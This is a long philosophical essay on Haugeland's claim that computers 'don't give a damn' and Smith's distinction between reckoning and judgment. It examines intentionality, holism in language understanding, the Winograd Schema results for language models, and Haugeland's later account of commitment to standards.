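# Reckoning and judgment in AI: can a calculating system be committed to the world?

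## What is the difference between calculating and thinking about the world?

In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the Canadian philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning from judgment, which people tend to lump together as "thinking". Reckoning is calculation in a broad sense, the processing of symbols or numbers that people can interpret as being about something. Judgment is thought that is accountable to the world and committed to getting it right. Smith held that AI systems, however skilful, only reckon. He built on the work of his friend John Haugeland, an American philosopher who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn".

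Haugeland (1945–2010) earned a degree in physics before turning to philosophy. He taught at Pittsburgh and then at Chicago, and the University of Chicago's *John Haugeland, scholar and former philosophy department chair, 1945–2010* (2010) singles out his work on AI and on the existentialist philosopher Martin Heidegger. For his doctorate at MIT, Smith (1950–2025) designed 3-LISP, a programming language meant to let a program reflect on its own operations. He later held a chair in AI and the human at Toronto. The University of Toronto's *In Memoriam* records his long, friendly quarrel with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer. Hinton thinks current chatbots understand what they are saying, and in the same way people do.

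### Reasoning as reckoning

The idea that thinking is a kind of calculation is much older than computers. Hobbes (1651) wrote in *Of Reason, and Science*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, that reason is "nothing but Reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting. Just as arithmeticians add numbers, he argued, logicians add two names to make an affirmation, and two affirmations to make a syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises. The Romans called accounts of money *rationes*, and Hobbes supposed that they had extended the word to reasoning in general.

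The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes* quotes one of his examples: every man is an animal, every animal is a body, so every man is a body. The shared term "animal" drops out and the other two terms are joined. But the same method would take us from "every man is an animal" and "some animal is a quadruped" to "some man is a quadruped", which does not follow. So the adding needs rules, and Hobbes did not get far in turning those rules into anything like arithmetic. The entry calls it over-dramatic to credit him, as Haugeland did, with launching AI.

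Hobbes also assumed that whoever reckons knows what the names mean, but computers would later reckon without knowing this. He compared people who reason without settled definitions to people who add up accounts without knowing the value of the words one, two and three. He wrote that a householder who totals his bills without asking what each one is for "does not know any thing; but onely beleeveth".

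That assumption leads to a puzzle, which Haugeland (1981) set out in *Semantic engines*. Whether a rule of reason applies to a thought depends on what the thought means, so it seems that someone in the head must understand the thoughts to apply the rules. But this inner person would have to think too, so we would be no nearer to explaining thinking. Haugeland claimed that the computer offers a way round the puzzle, because it follows rules without anyone inside who understands them.

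### How a semantic engine works

Haugeland defines a formal system as a game played with tokens. You specify one by giving the tokens, the starting position and the moves that the rules allow in any position. Chess is a formal system, and so is school algebra, where the tokens are equations. Such a game is self-contained, so things outside it, such as the weather, don't affect it. The position is always perfectly definite, and you can determine whether a move is legal in a finite number of checks. Any meaning the tokens have for people plays no part in the game. A computer is an *automatic* formal system, a physical device that makes the moves by itself.

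A device can add 27 and 18 using only a table with an entry for every pair of digits, with and without a carry mark. The right-hand column holds the marks "7" and "8", and the table's entry for that pair is "write 5 and carry". The next column holds "2", "1" and the carry mark, for which the entry is "write 4", so the device prints "45". If a farmer uses it to total the sheep in two fields and both counts are right, the total is right. But each step only matches shapes to shapes, and nothing in the table concerns sheep or even numbers. If ten sheep escaped after the count, the device would still print "45".

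The farmer can rely on the routine because its rules preserve truth, so if the inputs are true and every step follows the rules, the outputs are true. Haugeland's slogan was that if you take care of the syntax (the form of the symbols), "the semantics will take care of itself". He called a device that works this way a "semantic engine", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

The guarantee holds only where people have found rules that good. No practical rule picks the best move in most chess positions, so a chess program uses rules of thumb, such as never trading a queen for a pawn. It can follow these perfectly and still lose because a machine, as Haugeland put it, "can infallibly follow quite fallible rules".

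What connects the marks to numbers? Haugeland imagined a machine that prints familiar arithmetical signs in a senseless order. The output might be in code, with "1" standing for "equals" and so on. Haugeland tried two of the more than a trillion ways to reassign the fifteen signs.

| Printed marks | Read by code A | Read by code B |
|---|---|---|
| = 5 = 1 ÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 8 4 − 1 × 5 = | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |
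| + 1 − 5 9 4 0 | 5 = 6 ÷ 3 × 4 | 5 = 4 + 7 − 6 |

Code B makes every line true. Haugeland argued that preferring it is more than a matter of taste, because such codes are rare and this one lets people learn about numbers from the marks and predict the marks from what they know about numbers. So there is a real relation between the marks and arithmetic. But the machine runs the same way whichever code its readers adopt, and even if they adopt none.

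Interpretation is harder outside mathematics, because we can't judge it only by whether the system's outputs come out true. Questions and jokes are neither true nor false, and a true remark can be a useless answer to the question asked. An interpretation has to show that the system makes sense given its inputs and its other outputs. If a robot produces a certain token whenever a rabbit runs past, and we read that token as a report of a flaming giraffe, our interpretation is probably wrong. Haugeland knew of no satisfactory account of what it is to make sense, and he counted this among the deepest problems facing cognitive science.

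### Aboutness, borrowed and unborrowed

The question here concerns what philosophers call intentionality, which means being of or about something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, note that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing the term with intending to do something. Intentionality is also an unusual relation because a belief can be about something that doesn't exist, such as Santa Claus, whereas a person can only sit next to someone who exists.

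Haugeland introduced a distinction between original and derivative intentionality, or aboutness, which he explained in a 2006 interview, Pagondiotis and Haugeland's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. Derivative intentionality comes from something else that already has intentionality, while original intentionality does not. The intentionality of a map of Paris is clearly derivative, since the ink is about Paris because people draw and read maps that way. A belief that Paris is crowded seems different, since nobody has to read the belief for it to be about Paris. If all intentionality were derivative, it would be hard to see where it first came from.

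A thermometer is a more awkward case, because its mercury rises and falls with the temperature by a law of nature, whether or not anyone is looking. The philosopher Fred Dretske considered carrying information in this way to be a modest degree of intentionality. But a thermometer hanging in direct sun may show 40 degrees in a room at 20. The mercury is correctly tracking the temperature of its own bulb, so the reading is wrong only relative to what the user wanted to know, which was the temperature of the room. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory that explains intentionality in terms of lawful correlation has difficulty explaining how anything could misrepresent.

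Dennett and Haugeland's article has a neater example, the coin detector in an American drinks machine. A quarter puts the detector into a certain state, and if a metal slug does the same, we say the detector has made a mistake. If the machine is shipped to Panama, its owners there want it to accept quarter-balboas, which were for years struck from the same stock as American quarters and set off the same state. Accepting an American quarter is now the mistake. Nothing inside the detector has changed, but different responses are errors.

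Dennett rejected the conclusion most people draw from this, that the detector means nothing by its states and that we are different. He argued that natural selection designed our brains much as engineers designed the detector, so our own intentionality is also derived, and there is no sharp line between original and derived intentionality. If he was right, showing that a machine's meanings are derived would not show that they are inferior to ours.

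### Written rules and learned weights

Haugeland coined the phrase "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, for the approach that dominated the field for about a quarter of a century, until the mid-1980s. Programmers gave a GOFAI system a store of facts in symbolic form and explicit rules for drawing conclusions from them. Such a system might hold the expression SHEEP(DOLLY), together with a rule that wherever SHEEP(x) appears it may add ANIMAL(x). The program finds the matching pattern, substitutes the name and adds ANIMAL(DOLLY) to its store. If the programmers had written G17 for SHEEP and H4 for ANIMAL throughout, the program would have carried out the same steps. In practice these systems failed at finding the one relevant fact among the thousands they stored.

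A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network. It has billions of numerical weights arranged in layers instead of such a list of facts and rules. Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Each layer uses its weights to multiply and add these numbers, and mixes in numbers from earlier tokens. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next in a vast body of human writing, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

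A much older program shows how the two approaches connect. Arthur Samuel's checkers player, which McCarthy (1987), in his *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence*, describes, scored each position with a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × (kings) + w₂ × (single men) + w₃ × (control of the centre) + …

Samuel's program set its own weights by replaying games by masters and adjusting w₁, w₂ and the rest until the sum better predicted the moves that experts considered good. Language models get their weights in a broadly similar way, from a record of what people did. But once the weights are set, the program multiplies and adds, and those operations are no more about kings than the farmer's table is about sheep. Learning changes where the rules come from but doesn't bring the subject matter into the individual steps, so Haugeland's question about written rules also applies to learned numbers.

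A network that does arithmetic at one level of description may do something worth calling reasoning at another, so the fact that LLMs multiply numbers doesn't show that they cannot think. Haugeland insisted that one physical object can be many different machines at once, depending on the level at which we describe it, and he thought it foolish to say that all computers do is shuffle ones and zeros. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has a better reason for doubt. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026), she points out that LLMs get the world "on a silver platter", in text that people have already sorted into objects, properties and relations. If so, what their weights capture may be borrowed, as a map's content is. This worry is serious but hardly decisive, because much of what any educated person knows also came from books.

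### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that Haugeland's 1985 book, *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, misdescribed the field by presenting it as part of the theory that people are computers. McCarthy replied that AI is a branch of computer science, not biology, and studies how a machine should decide what to do to achieve its goals with limited information and computing power. He said the field claims only that "intelligent behavior can be realized computationally". If human thought depends partly on hormones that act in an analog way, that is a matter for physiologists. McCarthy's draft of February 1987 had called Haugeland's account "essentially correct", but by March he was writing that Haugeland had got the very idea wrong, though in an excellent book. Rapaport's *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind* later defended a similar distinction,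 arguing that the thesis worth holding is that cognition is computable, rather than that human cognition is computation.

This seems right as a description of the engineering, since nobody has to believe that brains predict tokens in order to train a language model. But the narrower claim is about behaviour, and it leaves open whether a system that behaves intelligently is thinking about anything.

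Haugeland had written that a device cannot be reasoning if it pays no attention to what its symbols mean, since what is reasonable depends on what they mean. McCarthy responded by asking whether a pocket calculator pays attention to the meaning of numbers, and warned of a regress. If applying a rule always required attending to its meaning, that act would need a further rule, and so on without end, so at some point "the logic must be built into the machinery". This argument has force because it also applies to people, since no single neuron attends to meanings. The fact that an adding routine doesn't attend to meanings therefore cannot show, on its own, that a large system made of such steps understands nothing.

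In 1981 Haugeland distinguished two arguments against thinking machines. The first is that they will never even act as if they had the common sense and values of people. The second is that they might, but would still be hollow because they lacked something, perhaps consciousness, original intentionality or caring. John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following rules, is an argument of the second kind. Haugeland thought the first argument was much more likely to succeed, but it has since become considerably weaker. Mitchell, who is no enthusiast, lists gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex code and fluent conversation among the achievements of AI reckoning, though she still finds it unreliable in novel situations.

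The case now depends more on the charge of hollowness, which Haugeland found hard to argue. He admitted that a robot would seem to hold opinions as its own if it acted on them, defended them and changed them when it met counter-evidence. The farmer who reads "45", sees that the field looks thin and goes to count again is doing something similar. Whether a calculating system could do this too depends on three questions. Can it think about the world, so that its states are about sheep or Paris in their own right and not only for the people who read its output? Can it care about the world, so that being wrong matters to the system and not just to its users? And can it know that its model of the world is a model, which the world may prove wrong at any moment?

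## What did Haugeland mean by saying that computers don't give a damn?

Haugeland made the remark in *Understanding natural language* (1979), an essay in the *Journal of Philosophy* about what it takes to follow ordinary speech and writing. He argued that readers make sense of a story partly by drawing on a concern with their own lives, which computers lack. He thought language was a good test of general intelligence because nobody can understand a text without understanding its topic. According to Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, he measured success by whether a text enables a candidate to answer the questions that it would enable competent people to answer.

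A program with only a dictionary and a grammar would do badly on this test. The lecturer imagines translating a sentence about a mince pie into Spanish one word at a time. If the dictionary's first entry for "mince" is chopped meat, the Spanish reader will expect a meat pie. The translator has to look at a larger whole to settle the meaning of the part. Haugeland called this dependence "holism" and distinguished four kinds, according to which whole the reader has to consult.

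### Chess moves and wet raincoats

Haugeland set three conditions for believing a claim that an unfamiliar object is playing chess. There must be a consistent way to pick out the object's inputs and outputs, there must be a manual that translates them into chess moves, and a sceptic must be able to play a game against the object. If the manual translates a double beep as "bishop takes pawn" and the object beeps twice when it has no bishop left, either the manual is wrong or the object isn't playing chess. One output on its own can't settle the question, because whether a move is legal or sensible depends on the position, which depends on all the earlier moves.

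Haugeland called this the holism of intentional interpretation, and it also applies to people. If a man lies down in the road, the Lancaster lecturer suggests, he may be tired, he may be protesting against lorries, or he may believe he is a strip of asphalt. Which explanation we accept depends on what else we think he believes. So the interpreter has to consider the whole pattern of behaviour, which no list of signals and their meanings contains. But once someone has studied whole games and compiled a good manual, a machine can apply it move by move. Haugeland therefore called this a "prior" holism, and he mentioned it mainly to distinguish it from the harder kinds.

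Common-sense holism is harder because the work is never finished. One of Haugeland's examples is "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammatically, "it" could refer to either the raincoat or the bathtub. Dictionary definitions of the two words don't include the fact that people put dripping coats where the water can drain away. Readers supply that fact themselves, usually without noticing.

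Adding the fact to the dictionary would not be enough. If I wash my raincoat in the bathtub because it is bigger than the sink, "it" is the bathtub, and the relevant fact is about size, not dripping. Any piece of common sense may turn out to be relevant, and the reader must ignore all the others, such as the colour of the coat. Haugeland called this "real-time" holism because it is "freshly relevant to each new sentence". Programmers later tried to write common sense down by hand. The best-known attempt was Cyc, which the philosopher Joseph Lemelin's *Haugeland's understanding* (*Continental Philosophy Review*, 2025) describes as the critics' standard example of a quixotic project.

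### The moon in the well

Haugeland illustrated situation holism with a folktale. One evening Khoja looks into a well and is startled to see the moon. He thinks it won't help anyone down there, so he throws in a hook on a rope, and the hook snags on a hidden rock. He pulls until the hook breaks loose and he lands on his back. From there he sees the moon in the sky, back where it belongs, and is proud of the good job he has done.

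The story never mentions a reflection. To get the joke, a reader has to keep track of both what happens and what Khoja thinks happens. The hook slips off a rock and the moon has been in the sky all along, but Khoja believes he has pulled the moon out of the well. The last sentence makes sense only if we know that he believes this and how he came to believe it.

Common sense tells us that water reflects, but that isn't enough to tell us what Khoja thinks he has hooked. Haugeland wrote that much of what makes sense to us is about "some (possibly unique) circumstance or episode", and dictionaries don't have entries for one-time events. He also pointed to mystery novels, which scatter their important clues so that only the whole plot shows which words needed careful handling.

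### A rat, a devil and a snake

In existential holism, the whole that readers consult is their own lives. Haugeland had a friend whose tame white rat followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that she could not move without risking crushing it. She lowered her jeans, "very sheepishly", and freed the rat, and passers-by applauded. A translator putting this into German has to choose among words for "sheepish" that suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that only someone who appreciates how embarrassing the incident was could choose correctly. He thought that people can be embarrassed only if they have a sense of themselves that is important to them and that events can awkwardly compromise.

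In another of his stories, Ralph asks Lucifer why someone so brilliant and beautiful was thrown out of heaven. Lucifer sits on a rock and tells Ralph to keep praising him. After some hours Ralph gets bored and suggests that they take turns. Lucifer sighs, "That's all I said." The joke depends on seeing that Lucifer is passing off the greatest betrayal as a small social blunder. According to the Lancaster lecturer, we recognise the trick because we have felt guilty ourselves and been tempted to make light of what we did.

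Haugeland's last example comes from Aesop. A farmer's son steps on a snake, which bites and kills him. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake bites the farmer's animals until the farm is nearly ruined. The farmer then brings a gift and proposes that they forget the matter, since they are even. The snake refuses because the farmer can never forget his dead son, and it can never forget its tail. The farmer treats the losses as debts that cancel out, which is reckoning in Hobbes's sense. A reader has to see why this sum is beside the point, although the fable doesn't explain it.

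In the earlier kinds of holism the whole was a game, a stock of knowledge or a plot. Here, Haugeland wrote, it is no longer even apparently in the text, but is "manifestly in the reader". His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Some texts turn on guilt, pride, folly or embarrassment, and a reader who misses these has not understood the text.
2. Only a being to whom such things can matter is able to grasp them.
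3. They can matter only to "a being that cares about who it is, as some sort of enduring whole".
4. So only such a being can understand these texts.
5. Ordinary conversation does not differ in kind from these texts.
6. So only such a being can read.

Haugeland thought that computers had no personality, so nothing could matter to them and they could not read. He added "at present", which leaves open whether a machine could one day care. The fourth step of the argument follows from the first three, and the sixth follows if we also grant the fifth. The second and fifth steps are the most open to doubt. The second makes caring a condition of grasping, and the fifth extends the argument from some texts to nearly all of them.

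### What language models have overturned

Hector Levesque proposed testing machines with sentences like the one about the raincoat. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) describes a collection of paired sentences that differ by only a word or two, where the difference changes what an ambiguous expression refers to. In "The trophy didn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The designers tried to choose sentences that are obvious to people but can't be resolved using statistics about which words occur together.

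People get about 95% of these right, and guessing gets 50%. At the only competition, in 2016, organisers gave six systems 60 similar pronoun problems, and the best system scored 58%. Researchers then turned to large language models and by 2019 were reporting scores above 90%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2023) conceded that machines had beaten the test. Two of the five authors, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped to design the test.

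Kocijan and his co-authors did not concede that the machines had common sense. Some of the items were easier than they looked. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A system can answer correctly just because people often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees. Such shortcuts worked for 37 of the 273 sentences in a widely used version of the test. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites a 2020 finding that changing the tense or substituting a synonym could disrupt the models of the time. We can infer little about current models from those weaknesses. The more lasting lesson Kocijan and his co-authors drew was that they had been wrong to assume that machines must use common sense to resolve pronouns because people do.

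Browning and LeCun (2023) argued in *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge* that choosing the right reading of a sentence seemed to test common sense only to people who accepted symbolic AI's view of how language and knowledge are related. Without that view, the task tests only skill with language. They concluded that no test conducted in language is likely to reveal much about common sense or real intelligence.

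This reply only partly helps Haugeland. If it is right, a high score doesn't refute the sceptic. But Haugeland's own evidence was linguistic, and if success with sentences about raincoats and trophies doesn't show common sense, then failure with them never showed a lack of it. The reply also seems too sweeping. Someone who can explain in writing how to get a sofa up a narrow staircase, and can adjust the plan when told about a low ceiling, has shown some understanding of sofas as well as of grammar.

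In *The Moon in the Well*, Ashliman (2008) collects versions of the title story from Turkey and Tibet and points to similar episodes in English and American books, so a language model has probably seen the story in training, perhaps with an explanation attached. A better test would be a new story with the same structure. Suppose a woman hears her own echo in a canyon, decides someone is trapped there and lowers a rope. When she gets tired of shouting, the voice stops, and she goes home pleased to have rescued somebody. The reader again has to work out what she believes and why, but can't rely on having seen the answer.

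Lemelin, who defends Haugeland's conclusion, accepts that current LLMs appear to meet the demands of all three earlier holisms. When asked about the raincoat, ChatGPT answered that the coat was wet, and explained that a wet bathtub would be no clear reason to leave the coat there. Haugeland's existential examples are no better as tests of performance. Software now routinely translates "sheepishly" with a German word for embarrassed, though nobody supposes that the software can be embarrassed. So if the second step of the argument is a prediction that an uncaring machine will choose the wrong word, that prediction has failed.

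### Care as more than an extra part

Lemelin defends the argument by saying it was never really a prediction of this kind. He distinguishes two views of understanding. On the *additive* view, a system gains understanding by acquiring more of something, such as parameters, training data or modules, and a person may be a language processor with a sense of self added. On the *transformative* view, caring changes what all the other abilities are, rather than being one more ability.

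Lemelin takes the distinction from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who applied it to people and other animals. Boyle holds that being rational changes perception itself, rather than adding reasoning to the perception that other animals have. When a person and a dog both see a ball, what their seeing has in common is "a generic structure that is realized in different ways". Lemelin argues similarly that when a person and an LLM both produce a sensible account of Aesop's fable, they need not share a single ability, understanding, to which the person adds feelings.

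Lemelin proposes that existential holism holds together the other three holisms in Haugeland's essay. He admits that the essay invites an additive reading, since Haugeland seems to go from one holism to the next as if each were a harder test than the last. For his proposal, Lemelin draws on Heidegger, who used "care" for the way people's own existence is an issue for them. In Heidegger's account, we find ourselves with a past we did not choose, are absorbed in what we are doing now, and are always heading towards something we might become.

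Lemelin matches each holism to one of these dimensions. The fixed rules of a game belong to the present, common sense is inherited from the past, and following a plot means anticipating the future. In a human life the three are inseparable because they are all aspects of one person's concern with how things are going. An LLM can use earlier words and predict later ones, but on this view it has no past or future of its own.

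The parallel is suggestive, but some of the matches look forced. Following the story of Khoja requires remembering what happened at least as much as anticipating what will happen, and knowing that wet coats drip helps predict the next puddle as much as it helps explain the last one. Even if the three dimensions belong together in people, we would need a further argument to show that anything that understands a sentence must have them in that form.

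The rival view is that a difference with no effect on behaviour is not a real difference. Agüera y Arcas (2022), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, argues that statistics "do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, write more cautiously that LLMs appear to have "some understanding of language", which suggests that understanding comes in degrees. A common analogy is that aeroplanes fly even though they don't flap their wings.

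Lemelin rejects the analogy, and he is right that it doesn't settle the matter, because some abilities are unlike flight. A parrot that squawks "I promise" at the right moment hasn't promised, because it hasn't bound itself to do anything. If understanding is like promising, producing the right words isn't enough. But someone has to show that understanding is like promising, and Haugeland's stories about rats and snakes don't show it. Haugeland meant them as cases in which an uncaring reader would get something wrong, and Lemelin can no longer use them that way, since he sees no sign of principled limits on what LLMs can output.

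He does point to one difference that matters in human lives, which is that a text can change its reader. Someone who has not spoken to a brother for ten years might read Aesop's fable, see that they have been keeping accounts like the farmer, and call him. An LLM can describe this effect on a reader, but the fable gives it no reason to reconsider a life of its own. This seems a real difference, though it may lie in what readers do with a text after they have understood it.

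### Feeling shame and knowing how it works

Shame usually involves an audience, real or imagined. People try to hide when they feel it, and friendly applause can relieve it, as it seems to have done for the owner of the rat. Letting down one's jeans causes shame on a campus path but not in a changing room. Someone who knew all this could choose the right German word and explain why the story is funny. They might still not be amused, since people can often explain a joke without laughing at it, or the reverse.

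It would also be too strict to demand that readers have felt the emotion a text is about. People who have never had children can understand the farmer. A swindler who feels no guilt may know exactly how to make a widow feel guilty for doubting him, and it would be odd to say that he doesn't understand guilt. Haugeland could accept both cases, because the second step requires only that something about who a person is matters to that person. The childless reader has other things to lose, and the swindler cares a great deal about himself.

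Haugeland might add that no list of facts about shame would ever be complete. What shames a surgeon may not shame a clown, and new occasions for shame arise all the time. Someone who cares how they appear can imagine being in the other person's place, but anyone else has to rely on the list. This was a strong argument in 1979, when programmers would have had to write the list themselves. Like the argument about common sense, which has the same form, it is weaker now because LLMs have picked up from text an open-ended grasp of what embarrasses people, without anybody writing the list.

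Language models learned about embarrassment from people who had been embarrassed. Stories of this kind seem to exist only because people cared what others thought of them, but it doesn't follow that every reader of the stories has to care.

### Does an apathetic person stop understanding?

If understanding depends on caring who one is, people who stop caring should stop understanding. But a woman who has become indifferent to her work, her reputation and her future could read that a minister has resigned in disgrace and explain what he did, why he is ashamed and why his colleagues are relieved. She would still seem to understand what she read.

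Apathy after a brain injury is a clearer example than depression. Many depressed people suffer from the thought that they are worthless, which they could not do without caring who they are. But some people with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to start actions, lose nearly all initiative and concern and are not distressed by the loss. They may sit for hours doing nothing, yet answer sensibly when asked a question.

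Lemelin usually writes of a *capacity* for care and responsibility, which suggests a reply. A sleeping pianist still has the ability to play the piano, and an apathetic person may likewise be able to care without caring at the moment. Apathetic people also learned their language during years when things did matter to them. If Haugeland is right about computers, an LLM has no such capacity or history, so the reply covers apathetic people but not LLMs.

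But the reply concedes a lot. Haugeland's examples suggested that a reader's concern helps during the reading itself, by showing the translator which word to choose. If the woman with the newspaper understands it while her concern is dormant, she must be relying on something else, presumably what she knows about people. Her earlier concern may explain how she learned this. In that case caring is a normal way for people to learn what shame is, but we would need a separate reason to think it is the only way anything could learn it.

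A defender of the transformative view could insist that she understands less than she used to. This is plausible for some texts. She might follow Aesop's fable perfectly well and no longer see why anyone would bother to tell it. But understanding less is a difference of degree, and the transformative view denies that the change is one of degree.

### All texts, or only some?

Haugeland claimed that existential holism is essential to understanding "any text that (in a familiar sense) has any meaning". He generalised from three stories by arguing that literature is not a special case and that "the most ordinary conversations are fraught with life and all its meanings". He made exceptions for a few highly restricted domains, naming playing chess, analysing mass spectra (measurements used to identify chemicals) and making airline reservations.

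These exceptions are hard to limit. If someone can understand "two seats to Chicago on Friday" without caring who they are, it isn't obvious why they couldn't understand a recipe, a weather report or a proof in geometry. The same is true of Haugeland's own raincoat sentence, since a reader has to know that people prefer dry floors but needn't share that preference. So for much of what people write, the argument gives no reason to think that an uncaring reader must miss the meaning.

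Haugeland's argument is stronger for conversation than for individual sentences. A conversation about a narrow topic can widen at any time. A customer who wants two seats to Chicago may add that the second is for her father, who has just left hospital and hates to be seen in a wheelchair. A booking agent who noticed only the number of seats would miss something important, and no one can predict which calls will include a remark like this. So anyone who is to handle open-ended conversation well needs some understanding of pride and humiliation. But the apathetic reader and the LLM both give us reason to doubt that this understanding always comes from caring.

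The agent could also have every fact about the father right and not care whether he ends up humiliated. We would think worse of the agent and might hesitate to leave the booking to them, but we would not usually say that they had failed to understand the request. Caring is part of understanding only if it affects what the agent's thoughts are about. Haugeland took up that idea in his later work, where the relevant kind of caring is a commitment to getting things right about the objects one is thinking of.

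## Why might thinking about something require commitment to getting it right?

Haugeland's later answer was that without such commitment there would be nothing for a thought to be right or wrong about. He developed it in "Truth and Rule-Following", in his 1998 book *Having Thought*, and in *Authentic intentionality* (2002). He argued that a thought is about a thing only if it can get that thing wrong, and that whether it does must depend on the thing itself. This is possible only where there are standards for what the thing can and cannot be. But standards have no force unless somebody is committed to them, in the sense of refusing to tolerate violations.

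In 1979 he had argued from stories about embarrassment and grief, so his argument mostly didn't apply to recipes and weather reports. The later argument covers those too, because a weather report can be wrong.

### Wrong, but not broken

In his interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland treated asking how anything can be about anything as equivalent to asking how there can be a difference between being right and being wrong about things. If a thought could never fail to fit its object, it would mean nothing to say that it did fit.

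A coin detector's errors are errors only because of what its owners want. Haugeland thought evolution doesn't set a similar standard for animals, because we can use biology to tell when a bird is malfunctioning, but not when a bird in good working order is wrong. He imagined a species of bird that evolved where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are safe, so the birds avoid yellow ones. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, discusses the case of a healthy bird that, in good light, turns away from one of the rare harmless yellow butterflies. Haugeland saw no grounds for saying that the bird mistook it for a poisonous one, since the butterfly is yellow and the bird did what normal birds do when they meet yellow.

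Toribio thinks he overlooked a kind of error. The bird may go hungry because of what it did, so something has gone wrong even though nothing in the bird is broken. She compares this to falling on the way out of her house because an optical illusion made her see ten steps where there are twelve. She calls such cases "mindless misrepresentation", and nobody is to blame for them.

Joe, a trained logician, makes a different sort of mistake. He knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St Louis, yet he says that St Louis is larger than London. We can ask Joe for his reasons, and he could see that they don't support what he said. He should have done better, which nobody would say of the bird. Toribio concludes that evolutionary theories can explain the bird's error but not Joe's, and that explaining Joe's may require explaining responsibility. This supports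 Haugeland's view of people, although it corrects his view of birds.

The standard for getting something right can't always be what other people do or believe. If everyone in a village greets by bowing, a newcomer who waves has got the greeting wrong, but the whole village can't get it wrong, because whatever the villagers all do is the greeting. They can all be wrong about the Sun, though, if they believe that it goes round the Earth. Haugeland thought that any account of objectivity had a fatal flaw if it left no room for everybody to be consistently mistaken.

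### A bishop on the wrong colour

Haugeland used chess to show how this could be possible. Chess has constitutive standards, the rules that fix what counts as a bishop or a rook. A lump of wood is a bishop because of its role in the game, and a bottle top could fill that role just as well.

Henry Jackman's critical paper *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes Haugeland's definitions of two kinds of skill that players of a game such as chess need. *Mundane* skills are abilities to recognise and handle what is in the game, such as telling a bishop from a pawn or seeing that the king is in check. *Constitutive* skills are abilities to tell whether what they have recognised accords with the game's standards. Each kind depends on the other, because players can't check a bishop's move without recognising the bishop, and there are no bishops to recognise unless there are standards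 for being one.

Suppose a chess player sees her bishop on c4, a light square, leaves the room, and comes back to find it on c5, a dark square. The two observations conflict only if she treats the piece as a bishop rather than a lump of wood, because bishops move diagonally and so stay on one colour for the whole game. She therefore knows that something is wrong. She may have misread the first square, this may be her other bishop, or somebody may have knocked the board. She checks the other pieces and her record of the moves until she finds out.

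Haugeland claimed that, in general, two observations conflict only under some standard. The standard also has to rule out things that people would notice if they happened, because otherwise no observation could reveal a mistake. A bishop that changes colour is conceivable, because a player could recognise it, but it isn't possible in chess. Haugeland called what is conceivable but impossible the "excluded zone".

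Now suppose the player decides that bishops sometimes change colour. Then she has no mistake to look for. If she treats every other rule the same way, she no longer has bishops, only pieces of wood on a board. Haugeland wrote that if people revise their skills casually, at the first sign of trouble, then all "testing" is a farce. Standards make error possible only while somebody insists on them, and this insistence is what he meant by commitment.

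The same pattern appears outside games. A walker seems to see a deer across a field, then comes closer and sees a cow. Jackman points out that these sightings conflict only if deer don't turn into cows. Given that standard, the later sightings can, in Haugeland's phrase, "gang up on" the first and show that it was a mistake. Without it, we could just as well say that the walker uses "deer" to mean "deer or distant cow", which would make the first sighting correct. Philosophers call the difficulty of ruling out such readings the disjunction problem.

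A chess program also rejects illegal moves, but it isn't committed to the rules. It differs from the player in how it responds when observations clash. The player goes back to the board to find out which of her observations was false. An ordinary chess program given an impossible position may report an error, but it doesn't try to find out where the bishop really is. Where the rules came from can't be what matters. A program edited to let bishops move sideways would enforce the new rule just as reliably, but a child who learned that rule from an uncle would insist on it too.

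### The flask that lost weight

A chemistry student weighs a sealed flask before a reaction and gets 250.0 grams. Afterwards she gets 249.2. The constitutive standard here is the law that chemical reactions neither create nor destroy mass. Given this law, the two readings and her belief that the flask stayed sealed can't all be right, but she can't tell from the law alone which is wrong. She examines the stopper, finds a crack through which gas has escaped, and repeats the experiment with a new stopper. This time both readings are 250.0 grams.

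Haugeland held that to take a statement as a law is to "insist or require" that results be compatible with it, according to *Giving a Damn*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a collection of essays on his work. Someone who insists on this can still listen to evidence. The student keeps the second reading, treats it as a problem and looks for the cause, and she might not have found one.

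In the interview, Haugeland called this putting claims at risk, and said it requires both careful experimental practice and laws that rule out some conceivable results. Astrologers don't take this risk, because a horoscope that promises a challenging week is compatible with nearly any week. Haugeland added that someone who didn't give a damn about conflicts between results and theory "couldn't possibly be a scientist".

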